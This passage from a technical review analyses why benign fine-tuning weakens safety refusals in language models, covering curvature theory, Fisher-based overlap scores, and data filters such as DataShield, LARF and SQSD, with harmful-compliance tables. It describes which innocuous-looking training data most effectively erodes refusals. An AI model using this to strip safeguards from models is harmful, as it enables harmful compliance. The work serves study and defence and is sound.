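To study the second case, Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path that follows the negative gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of the benign loss at the start and $\nabla g$ is the matrix of its rates of change, the parameters after a short time $t$ are

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

For ordinary training at a constant learning rate, $t$ corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. The first term gives the straight line that a first-order analysis assumes, and the next term gives the bend away from that line.

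A made-up model with two parameters shows the effect. The parameter $x$ matters only for the benign task, while $s$ also affects refusals. Both start at zero, and the benign loss is

$$L(x,s)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + xs.$$

The slope of this loss in $s$ equals $x$, which is zero at the start, so the first step does not change $s$. But training raises $x$, which creates a slope in $s$, and $s$ begins to fall. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $-t^2/2$. If moving $s$ reduces alignment by $s^2/2$, alignment falls by about $t^4/8$. This is 0.0000125 at $t=0.1$ and 0.0002 at $t=0.2$, which is 16 times as large.

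Springer and colleagues generalise this with three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let $P$ project onto the $d$ most sensitive directions of $F$. The sensitivity must lie almost entirely in those directions, with only a small remainder $\varepsilon$ elsewhere. The benign gradient must start nearly perpendicular to them, so that $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$. Finally, the bend must push into them with at least a certain strength:

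$$\lVert F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\rVert \ge \gamma.$$

Under these conditions, they show that the displacement along the sensitive directions, weighted by sensitivity, is at least about

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t,$$

with an error of order $t^3$. Squaring the main term and halving it gives $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies this lower bound on the damage by 16.

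When the first gradient points along the sensitive directions, the displacement grows in proportion to $t$ and the damage in proportion to $t^2$. Over short times, this causes damage faster than curvature does. In the theory, early overlap therefore matters in its own right, and curvature matters most for data that an overlap score would rank as safe. Guo and colleagues' low-overlap examples may be such cases, although their one-sided ranking does not show that the gradients were perpendicular to any safety-related direction.

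### Limits of the fourth-power law

The law is a lower bound for the beginning of training, and it assumes a smooth path of very small steps. It does not cover AdamW, and it concerns the divergence between predictions, not harmful compliance. Even in this setting, the term $\varepsilon t$ is larger than the curvature term until $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, so the guarantee starts only after that point.

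The last step of the February proof also has a gap, because it subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a bound of order $t^4$, and for small $t$ the error is larger. A fourth-power rate is still expected if the first gradient leaves the probabilities of all safe answers unchanged to first order, since those probabilities then change in proportion to $t^2$ and the divergence in proportion to $t^4$. But the curvature of the model's log-probabilities adds a term of the same size, which could cancel the bend, and the three conditions don't rule this out.

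The third condition, that the benign loss bends the path towards regions that refusal is sensitive to, is also an assumption about the particular dataset, and the theorem does not establish how often it holds. The February paper nevertheless describes fragile alignment as "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent on curved manifolds". Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), four of the original eight authors, are more cautious in a June abstract. They present the conditions as sufficient for degradation, and write that curvature "can induce" drift into sensitive regions and that static first-order protection "can fail".

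The fourth-power law can't describe a whole fine-tuning run. In Cao and colleagues' runs that weakened refusals, the median rise in harmful compliance went from 9 points at step 25 to only 22 points at step 200. Under the law, eight times as many steps would multiply the rise by 4,096. Compliance can't exceed 100%, so these measurements don't refute the theory for the first few steps.

The effect of learning-rate warmup is harder for the theory to explain. Warmup prevented nearly all of the damage in Qi, Panda and colleagues' benign runs, but if training followed a smooth path, warmup should hardly change where such long runs end. Large individual steps must therefore matter in a way that the theory leaves out. Curvature may still be responsible, but it would act through overshooting rather than a slow turn.

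### Curvature of the old behaviour

The curvature of the benign loss bends the training path, while the curvature of the refusal loss determines how much a given movement raises the refusal loss. This second curvature can weaken refusals even when the path is straight.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) measures this second kind of curvature in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data, then resumed training it on pretraining data, which gradually erased what it had learned from fine-tuning. At each step of this later phase, they split the change in the loss on the fine-tuned behaviour into a first-order term, which depends on gradient overlap, and a second-order term, which depends on curvature. The second-order term mattered more when the fine-tuning had used a higher proportion of narrow data. The loss was also more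 sharply curved along the direction of the later updates.

Fine-tuned behaviour can therefore disappear even when the gradients of the old and new data do not conflict. This supports the general idea that a first-order score can miss damage. However, the model has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the chat models in most of the refusal studies, and the experiment did not involve refusals or test whether the path bends as Springer and colleagues propose.

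*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, another theoretical paper, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, finds that side effects can occur without curvature. It studies a model that learns a few examples while its parameters barely move. If moving the parameters in any direction the examples can push them has at least some minimum effect on the outputs for other inputs, then learning the examples must change those outputs too. The guaranteed change grows with the square of this minimum effect and with the size of the edit on the training examples. Keeping the parameters close to their starting point does not prevent it.

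The two theories start from opposite assumptions. Springer and colleagues assume that the first gradient is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, whereas Awasthi and colleagues assume overlap in every direction that the training examples can use. The second theory is limited to a squared-error loss, its guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, and its experiments used linear and simple nonlinear models. It bounds how much the outputs change but does not predict whether they change towards compliance.

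### Testing the safety Fisher against gradient-matched data

Springer and colleagues tested part of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, using seven fine-tuning datasets. One was the set of 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected by matching gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the experiment is one of the most direct tests of what gradient similarity detects. If high-scoring examples do damage by changing parameters that safe behaviour is sensitive to, the weight changes they cause should align strongly with the high-curvature directions of the safety Fisher.

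To estimate the Fisher, the researchers took 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They computed the gradient of each answer for every weight matrix and compressed it to 4,096 numbers by random projection. They then fine-tuned the models, compressed each matrix's change $\Delta W$ in the same way, and calculated an overlap score

$$\text{OS} = (R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W))^{\top} F\,(R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)),$$

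where $R$ is the random projection and $\text{vec}$ writes the matrix as one long list. This is the quadratic formula for the loss of alignment without the factor of one half.

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the fine-tuned models' answers to the 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the average harmfulness score.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
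|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SAMSum | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 gradient-matched Alpaca examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

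Under full fine-tuning, the gradient-matched examples damaged the Llama model far more than random Alpaca examples did (3.70 against 1.76), and about as much as the two sets of bad advice. The selection by He and colleagues thus carried over to a newer, smaller model from the same family.

The overlap score did not reflect this. It was clearly higher for bad advice and openly harmful data than for SAMSum, random Alpaca and GSM8K, but it did not clearly separate the gradient-matched examples from those harmless-looking sets. The risky financial advice and bad medical advice sets aren't strictly benign, because their answers are harmful, so the gradient-matched set is the only benign one that Springer and colleagues chose for its ability to do damage.

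Full fine-tuning on GSM8K raised Qwen's harmfulness score to 3.42, close to the score after training on the gradient-matched examples. If GSM8K's overlap with the safety Fisher was as low as Springer and colleagues describe for benign data in general, the overlap score did not predict this damage either.

### Why the score might have missed it

Springer and colleagues suggest this may be because the random projection added too much noise or because Alpaca is too diverse compared with datasets about a single subject.

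Noise is a plausible reason. After compression to 4,096 numbers, two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016 by chance, so a weaker real overlap would be hard to detect. Averaging over 100 safe answers does not remove this noise, because the score adds up squares, which can't cancel. The whole score, including the noise, also grows with the size of the weight change, and an update twice as large in the same direction scores four times as high. The score may have separated some of the other datasets by how far they moved the weights. Dividing the score by the squared size of the update would test this.

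Data diversity is a weaker explanation. Gradients from varied examples partly cancel, which could make the total update smaller. But the selected examples, many of which ask for lists, are less varied than Alpaca as a whole, and the model still lost its refusals.

The safe answers used to compute the Fisher information may also matter. Evidence from token positions suggests that benign data does much of its damage at the first few words of an answer. Fisher information computed over complete safe answers also reflects many later words specific to the subject, which could hide a change at the opening.

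The overlap score uses the total weight change at the end of training, so it already includes any curvature in the path. If the gradient-matched examples had first moved the model in a harmless direction and then turned it into the original sensitive subspace, the score should have risen. The result therefore counts against both direct pressure on this subspace and a later drift into it, unless the sensitive directions themselves rotated during training so that the original Fisher no longer described them.

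This is evidence against one precise version of the claim that gradient similarity works by detecting when data would change safety-critical parameters. It is weaker evidence about effects on the refusal direction or the first answer token, which a noisy average over all weights could easily miss.

### The different picture under LoRA

With LoRA, the Llama model scored 1.18 after fine-tuning on the gradient-matched examples and 1.31 after random Alpaca examples, compared with 1.11 before fine-tuning. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, and differences this small are probably noise. So whatever made the selected examples so damaging under full fine-tuning was absent with LoRA or too weak to matter.

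LoRA did train the model, since 100 examples of risky financial advice took it to 4.71. But the researchers used the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, whereas Guo and colleagues used a rate four times as high for LoRA, so the Alpaca examples might have done more damage at a higher rate. On Qwen, where the learning rate was twice as high as on Llama, the selected examples reached 3.15 under LoRA and the random ones 2.68.

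The overlap score also failed to track damage across datasets under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher a poor guide. They suggest that the curvature condition may be especially important for LoRA, but they could not test this because computing the bend took too much compute. Their experiment therefore supports, at most, the first of the theory's three conditions and the quadratic formula for damage.

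Its support for the first condition is also limited. The eigenvalues of the estimated Fisher fell steeply in every kind of weight matrix, as the theory requires. But for any model, a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, out of 4,096 here, so only the steep fall within those 100 is informative. The LoRA figures for SAMSum and GSM8K, both 1.10, also contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

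### Flat but fragile refusals

*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares the curvature of refusals before and after fine-tuning, which Springer and colleagues did not do. Guo and colleagues computed the Fisher for each weight matrix in a Llama model from 100 harmful requests paired with fixed refusals and, for comparison, from 100 SciQ science questions paired with their correct answers. They call the largest eigenvalue of each matrix's Fisher its sharpness.

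Curvature was concentrated in fewer directions for refusals than for science questions (SciQ). The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the 64 largest for refusals and 27.1% for SciQ. In one of the last layers, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. This agrees with the low-rank part of Springer and colleagues' theory.

The absolute sharpness values fit less well with a sharp safety subspace. Training the model on about 10,000 further refusals lowered sharpness by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. In the output matrix of the last layer's MLP, sharpness rose to 11.2 times its previous value, compared with 1.2 times for a model trained on SciQ and then on 100 Alpaca examples.

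Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning makes the last layers' route to refusal sharp again, and that this explains why refusals fail while other abilities mostly survive. When they patched internal states between the two models, they again found the largest effect in the final layer. But comparing the model's sharpness before and after the damage can't show whether the increase in sharpness caused it.

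Some of the changes may reflect only how confident the model was in its refusals. The measurement uses fixed refusals, and the harmful requests came from the same dataset that taught the model to refuse. As a model becomes more confident in an answer, the gradient on that answer shrinks. Suppose only two first words are possible and the model gives the refusal word a probability of 0.90. The gradient at the logits is $(-0.10,\,0.10)$, and its squared length is 0.02. At a probability of 0.99, the squared length is 0.0002. The measured curvature at that token falls a hundredfold without any other change in the model.

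By the same arithmetic, lowering the refusal word's probability from 0.99 to about 0.967 raises its squared gradient 11.2 times. Training on Alpaca made the model less certain to refuse, so some increase is expected. But confidence can't explain the whole pattern, because sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose in the last. The way the layers pass on the gradient must also have changed.

A Fisher that averages over the model's own possible answers would depend less on confidence. In the two-word example, it would fall about ninefold as confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.99, instead of a hundredfold. Repeating the comparison with that version would show how much of the flattening is real.

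Whatever its cause, the flattening gave little protection. After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, harmful compliance was 63.4% in the model trained with 10,000 extra refusals and 76.2% in the released model. If damage were proportional to initial curvature, as in the quadratic formula, a hundredfold reduction in curvature should have made a much larger difference for a similar weight change. Fine-tuning must have moved the weights well outside the region where the formula is accurate.

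A very confident refusal can have low curvature and still be fragile. When the refusal word has a probability of 0.9999, a small change to the logits barely affects that probability, so the local curvature is tiny. A larger change can still make another word more likely. The Fisher information at the starting point measures only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't show how large a change would overturn the refusal.

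The measurements also point to different locations for the sensitive parameters. Guo and colleagues saw the largest change in the last layer's MLP. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning updates overlapped most with the safety Fisher in the query and key matrices, which determine what each token attends to. In Cao and colleagues' study, models with weakened refusals diverged from the others well before the final layer. The three findings would be consistent if the damage began in attention and became visible at the output, but nobody has traced it through one model.

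### Training for a flatter loss

Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. It first moves the parameters slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the actual step. ASAM should reduce the damage if curvature contributes to it.

After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the released Qwen2.5-7B complied with 32.7% of harmful requests under ASAM and 63.6% under ordinary full fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 63.3% and 75.4%. The ASAM runs used batches half as large and took twice as many steps, so fewer steps can't explain the lower compliance. But with 5,000 examples, ASAM's advantage almost disappeared for the Llama model (68.5% against 71.2%), and the Qwen model complied more often under ASAM than under ordinary fine-tuning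 (60.3% against 57.9%).

These results are consistent with curvature playing a role early in training. But ASAM flattens the loss on the benign examples, not the loss on refusals, and it preserved more of both models' general knowledge at 100 examples. It may have protected refusals by changing the models less overall.

### A direction back towards earlier training

Poppi and Lukas propose in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) that benign fine-tuning may also partly undo the later stages of a model's training. In their view, the long early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour, and safety training moves the model only a short distance from it. Further training on almost anything then tends to move the model part of the way back.

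They test this with a reversion direction in the model's activations, which they define from training history rather than from a comparison between harmful and harmless requests. It points from the later model back towards a reference that stands for the dominant earlier phase. They then compare this direction with the change in the model's activations during fine-tuning.

After the first update, the cosine between the change and the reversion direction was already 0.429, and by step 20 it was 0.647. The share of the squared change along that direction thus rose from 18% to 42%. In all 24 combinations of run and step that Poppi and Lukas examined, the alignment exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions.

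That comparison is a weak test. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so even unrelated changes can line up with a prominent direction far more often than random changes do. A better baseline would be the difference between two models whose training had nothing to do with safety.

An intervention provides stronger evidence. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction during fine-tuning, final harmfulness was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss in task performance. The final cosine changed from 0.648 to −0.211. Removing the movement completely would have left a cosine of zero, so the blocked models moved somewhat in the opposite direction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from pushing the model away from its earlier state as well as preventing its return. Poppi and Lukas call the direction a causally relevant mediator in their setup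 but do not claim that it is the only direction for safety.

The timing gives limited support to the idea that drift builds up during training. The alignment grew over the first 20 steps, as expected if the path bends, but it was already substantial after the first update and almost identical at steps 20 and 100. Most of the pull towards the earlier state seems to be present from the start or very soon after, and a first-order score could in principle detect it.

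This suggests that benign and harmful gradients might also overlap because both move a model back towards its earlier state. Harmful examples do this by training it to answer requests that it learned late in training to refuse. Some benign examples could do it without acting on anything specific to refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues likewise found that directions which amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. The reversion account would gain support if updates from He and colleagues' highest-scoring examples moved models further along the reversion direction than equally large updates from low-scoring ones.

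## Scores that read internal structure directly

Gradient overlap adds up everything that two training updates have in common. It may predict damage because part of that sum reflects how strongly the updates alter an internal structure involved in refusal. If so, a score that measures only this effect should rank benign examples at least as well and pick mostly the same ones. Researchers have built scores of roughly this kind that beat the two-sided gradient score in their own tests, but it is much less clear whether they pick the same examples.

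### DataShield: a shift towards compliance

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first examined what benign fine-tuning changes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They read the model's state at the last input token for requests from DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests. From the middle layers on, fine-tuning moved this state clearly towards compliance, but only slightly along the direction that separates harmless from harmful requests. In a two-dimensional plot of the states, harmful and harmless requests still formed separate clusters. They conclude that benign fine-tuning makes the model more compliant without impairing its ability to recognise harm. Their evidence is a set of plots from one model, but Cao and colleagues' probes gave similar evidence in many more models.

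The DataShield score has three steps. The first finds the compliance direction from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a complying answer and a refusal. If $h_l(x,y)$ is the average state at layer $l$ over the tokens of answer $y$, the direction is

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h_l(x_i, y_i^{\text{comply}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h_l(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}}).$$

The second step chooses a layer by how cleanly this direction separates the two kinds of answer:

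$$\text{CAS}(l) = \frac{v_l^{\top} S_l^{\text{between}}\, v_l}{v_l^{\top}\big(S_l^{\text{between}} + S_l^{\text{within}}\big) v_l}.$$

The matrix $S^{\text{between}}$ describes the variation between complying answers and refusals, and $S^{\text{within}}$ describes the variation inside each group. The compliance-aware score (CAS) is therefore the share of the variation along $v_l$ that distinguishes the two groups. It was highest at layer 14 in Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and at layer 19 in Qwen2.5.

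The last step scores each benign example. For a request $x$ with training answer $y'$, where the model itself would have answered $y$, the shift at the chosen layer is

$$\text{CSS}(x) = \big(h(x,y') - h(x,y)\big)\cdot \hat v.$$

An answer that the model would have written anyway has a shift of zero. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers does little damage.

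In practice, Zhang and colleagues skip the model's own answer, which is slow to generate, and subtract the state at the last token of the prompt instead. As a result, the model's own answers no longer score zero. To justify the shortcut, they report a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average shift and GPT-4's rating of how compliant the dataset's answers are. But they ran this check on sets of complying answers and refusals, so it shows that the score separates the two but not that it can rank complying answers to harmless requests.

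### LARF: a layer chosen by its effect on refusals

Layer-aware representation filtering (LARF) chooses its layer by intervention. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, wrote 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, with phrases such as "kill time". They scaled the weights of one layer up and down by a fraction $\alpha$ and counted the refusals, $c_l$, each time. The chosen layer has the largest

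$$k_l = \max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l(1+\alpha)-c_l(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

The search chose layer 13 in Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5. Each is one below DataShield's choice, a difference that may only reflect how the layers are numbered. The search started at layer 11, so it could not have chosen most of layers 6 to 12, the range that earlier work on safety layers had identified in Llama-3.

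LARF then compares the state $r$ at the end of each benign answer with two averages, one over harmful requests with harmful answers and one over the same requests with refusals:

$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

This is the two-sided score computed from internal states instead of gradients. Leaving out the refusals made the selection worse at both ends of the ranking, much as He and colleagues found with gradients.

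### Results against the two-sided gradient score

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on either the 1,000 highest-ranked or the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples under each score. The table gives rates of harmful compliance on DirectHarm4, with the highest-ranked set before the slash and the lowest-ranked after it. Before fine-tuning, the rates were between 9.5% and 12.8%.

| Model and data | Random | Two-sided gradient | LARF | DataShield |
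|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 36.8% | 51.3 / 30.0% | 50.5 / 1.3% | 63.8 / 1.5% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 37.0% | 79.3 / 55.5% | 81.5 / 9.5% | 91.0 / 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 26.3% | 28.5 / 4.0% | 38.3 / 0.0% | 47.0 / 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 21.5% | 75.8 / 31.5% | 82.8 / 5.5% | 84.8 / 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 26.3% | 37.3 / 12.3% | 45.3 / 0.0% | 45.5 / 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 26.8% | 72.5 / 46.5% | 76.0 / 19.3% | 83.5 / 10.2% |

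Across all 18 comparisons, including those on HarmBench and HEx-PHI, DataShield's highest-ranked examples did more damage than the gradient score's, by a median of about 11.5 points. The difference is more striking among the examples ranked lowest, which should be the safest. On Dolly, the gradient score's lowest-ranked examples still did more damage than random ones, while DataShield's left the two Llama models safer than before fine-tuning and Qwen2.5 about as safe.

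The size of these gaps is uncertain. LARF also matched or beat the gradient score in all 18 of Li and colleagues' comparisons, but the margin on Llama-3 was always under 5 points. Their largest gap on DirectHarm4 was 49.5% against 11.0%, for Llama-3.1 on Alpaca, but Zhang and colleagues got 38.3% against 28.5% when they repeated that comparison. Even the random baselines differ between papers. For Llama-3.1 on Dolly, the LARF paper reports 54.0% and the DataShield paper reports 21.5%.

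The scores ranked similarly when used for filtering. After fine-tuning on 10,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1 complied with 61.8% of the DirectHarm4 requests. Removing the riskiest fifth of the examples lowered this rate to 52.0% with the gradient score, 39.5% with LARF and 32.5% with DataShield. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 61.8% to 60.3%, 34.8% and 26.8%, in the same order. The Dolly results are less reliable because the table contains identical rows for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, probably from copying errors.

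The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 reads only the text of each example, not the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 Dolly examples it rated least safe led to 82.5% in Llama-3 and 80.0% in Qwen2.5, more than with the gradient score. It did poorly at identifying safe data, and its lowest-risk Dolly examples still led to between 51 and 67%. All these scores may partly be detecting borderline content in Dolly, since some of its examples are only loosely benign. One that DataShield ranked high explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer to get out of school.

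### A danger direction in the weights

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) work with weights instead of internal states. They fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 harmful examples and called the resulting weight change the danger direction. They obtained a safety direction in the same way, using DPO training on safety preferences. When they fine-tuned three models on Alpaca or Dolly, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

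This drift may not be specific to danger. The danger direction and the benign update both come from supervised fine-tuning, whereas the safety direction comes from DPO. Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates closely resemble each other, so the weight change from training on mathematics might produce the same steady rise.

Their score, called SQSD, measures how far one training step on an example $z$ would move each weight matrix $m$ towards danger and away from safety:

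$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle.$$

This is very close to gradient overlap. One step on $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g(z)$. If the danger direction also came from a single step on harmful data, it would be $-\eta\,\bar g_{\text{harm}}$, and the inner product of the two would be $\eta^2\langle g(z), \bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle$. SQSD replaces the anchor gradients of the two-sided score with the results of whole training runs, and normalises each matrix separately. It doesn't use a refusal direction or a safety-critical layer, so its success supports comparing updates but provides little evidence about which internal structure matters.

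To first order, an example scores high on the danger side if the harmfully trained model assigns a higher probability to its answer than the starting model does. The probability could be higher because the answer complies or because it is written in the style of the harmful examples.

To test the score, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, taken from the top of each ranking to the bottom. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly. The gap is the harmful compliance rate after training on the top group minus the rate for the bottom group, averaged over all settings. The last column gives the number of settings in which the rate fell steadily from the top group to the bottom.

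| Score | What it reads | Average gap | Steady decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, two danger directions | One-step weight update | 49.9 points | 10 of 12 |
| Safety reward model | Text of the example | 43.8 points | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | State at one layer | 33.8 points | 0 of 6 |
| Two-sided gradient score | Gradient | 6.7 points | 1 of 6 |

Unlike the other scores, SQSD had the advantage of taking its danger-side gradients from a model most of the way through a benign fine-tuning run, at a checkpoint where safety is changing quickly. Wang and colleagues usually used the most sensitive checkpoint, but sometimes chose a lower-ranked one when the first checkpoint's scores did not consistently predict the damage. They therefore tuned the score partly on the outcome it was meant to predict. In an insensitive starting state, the gap for Qwen3 on Dolly shrank from 68.7 to 37.3 points.

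Their version of the two-sided score may also be weaker than the original idea, because it subtracts the overlap with two safe anchors, each at full weight. In the earlier made-up example, the harmful anchor is $10u+s$ and a safe anchor is $10u-s$, so subtracting two such safe anchors leaves $-10u+3s$. The shared direction $u$, which is unrelated to refusal, then dominates the score again.

This could help explain a failed replication. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alpaca, where He and colleagues had their clearest success, the top group led to 5.3% and the bottom group to 6.0%. The groups were also ten times as large as He and colleagues' selections, and the training used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

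### Which examples each score picks

The papers describe their high-ranked examples quite differently.

| Score | Data described | Typical high-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided gradient (He and colleagues) | Alpaca, Dolly | Lists; short mathematics answers with a hate-speech anchor |
| One-sided gradient (Reddy and colleagues) | Tulu 3 | Failed code runs, arithmetic told as a story, simple functions |
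| LARF (Li and colleagues) | Alpaca, Dolly and three task datasets | Long answers, often point by point |
| DataShield (Zhang and colleagues) | Dolly | Brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers |

Part of the disagreement comes from the datasets. Dolly labels its examples by category, so Zhang and colleagues could report that brainstorming and open questions ranked high while classification and information extraction ranked low. Brainstorming requests often call for lists, so the same examples could also fit He and colleagues' description. LARF's selections combine both traits. Among its top 1,000 Alpaca examples for Llama-3, 516 had point-by-point answers, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000, and the answers averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138.

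For all three models, LARF's top Alpaca examples were longer and more often in list form than average, although the number of lists varied from 516 to 872 depending on the model.

How the scores treat length explains more. He and colleagues' score uses only the first ten answer tokens, so an answer's total length barely affects it. LARF and DataShield use the whole answer, and their reference sets contrast complying answers with refusals, which are usually much shorter. Both scores may therefore favour long answers and lists simply because of their length and format. The compliance direction includes every difference between the two sets of answers, including format, so DataShield, like the gradient score, does not measure an isolated refusal mechanism.

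Gradients have the opposite bias, towards short answers, unless researchers normalise them. When Wang and colleagues left out the normalisation, the top group's answers averaged 12 tokens, and the gap on Dolly fell from 68.7 to 12.5 points. The first token and the end-of-answer token had especially high losses in short answers, which have few other tokens to bring down the average.

Answer length can also distort the measured damage. Training Qwen3 on the shortest Dolly answers, which averaged three tokens, led to only 1.8% harmful compliance. But a model that has learned to answer in three tokens can hardly give detailed help with anything, even if it no longer refuses. The Dolly examples that LARF ranked lowest averaged 14 to 19 tokens, so some of their apparent safety may come from brevity. Comparing groups matched for answer length would show how much.

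Reddy and colleagues' selections are the hardest to explain if the score detects only pressure against refusal. Their filter removed 20% of Tulu 3 overall but about 40% of two subsets of safety data, and the removed examples included a stock refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Training on a refusal should strengthen refusals, so the one-sided overlap must also detect shared subject matter. The filter still made the trained models safer.

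No paper reports how many examples two different methods both select. Li and colleagues measured only the overlap between LARF's own selections when it reads different layers. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared examples divided by the number of distinct examples across both sets. The selection from the chosen layer overlapped relatively little with those from other layers. Two random sets of 1,000 from 50,000 Alpaca examples would share about 20, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.01.

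### What a win proves

When DataShield beats the gradient score, the result shows that a shift along the compliance direction helps predict future damage, but not that gradient overlap predicts damage because of the same shift. Both scores could be tracking list format, for example, with DataShield tracking it more accurately.

The two scores are also mathematically related. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the harmful example in a gradient overlap with the model's activation along a direction $v$. One training step on $z$ changes that activation for another input $x'$ by about

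$$-\eta\; v^{\top} J(x')\,J(z)^{\top}\,\delta(z),$$

where $J$ describes how the parameters affect the state at the chosen layer and $\delta(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that state. If $J(x')J(z)^{\top}$ is treated as the identity matrix, only $-\eta\,v\cdot\delta(z)$ remains. Replacing $-\delta(z)$ with the difference between the training answer's state and the model's own gives the shift that DataShield uses. The last replacement is a rough approximation, and the one before it discards any measure of whether a change learned on $z$ would carry over to $x'$, a harmful request.

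Kowal and colleagues also compared scores that used the same training-example gradients and differed only in the reference, which isolates the reference's effect better than comparing unrelated scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad advice, insecure code or similar faults. Ranking examples by their effect on an "evil" direction removed the resulting misbehaviour better than ranking them by their effect on particular harmful outputs. A direction can therefore be a better reference than a set of examples, at least when the training data is openly flawed. Nobody appears to have repeated this test with benign data and the refusal direction.

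The lowest-ranked examples give some indirect evidence on whether gradient overlap and compliance shift measure the same thing. If overlap were a noisy measure of the shift, the examples it ranks lowest should mostly have low shifts and do less damage than random examples. They did less damage on Alpaca. On Dolly, they did more damage than random examples in all three of Zhang and colleagues' models, but less in all three of Li and colleagues'. In the DataShield runs on Llama-3, the Dolly examples ranked lowest by the gradient score led to 55.5% and those ranked lowest by DataShield led to 2.0%, so the two sets must have had little in common.

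## What happens when a structure is protected or restored

Several parts of a model change together during fine-tuning, so researchers cannot tell from a score or a probe which change makes refusals fail. Interventions give better evidence. If copying one internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restores refusals, the change in that state was part of the cause. If holding a structure in place during training preserves refusals, the damage probably depends on changing that structure, unless the restraint also slowed the model's other changes.

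### Copying states between models

Cao and colleagues left open whether the change at the template's last token causes refusals to fail. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports the kind of experiment that could settle this. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 extra refusals, then compared the resulting model before and after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

They first read out what each layer seemed to favour at that token. A transformer normally turns only its last state into logits. The logit lens applies the same final step, a normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$, to the state $h_\ell$ after any layer $\ell$:

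$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell), \qquad m_\ell = \max_{t\in\mathcal{R}} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_{\ell,t}.$$

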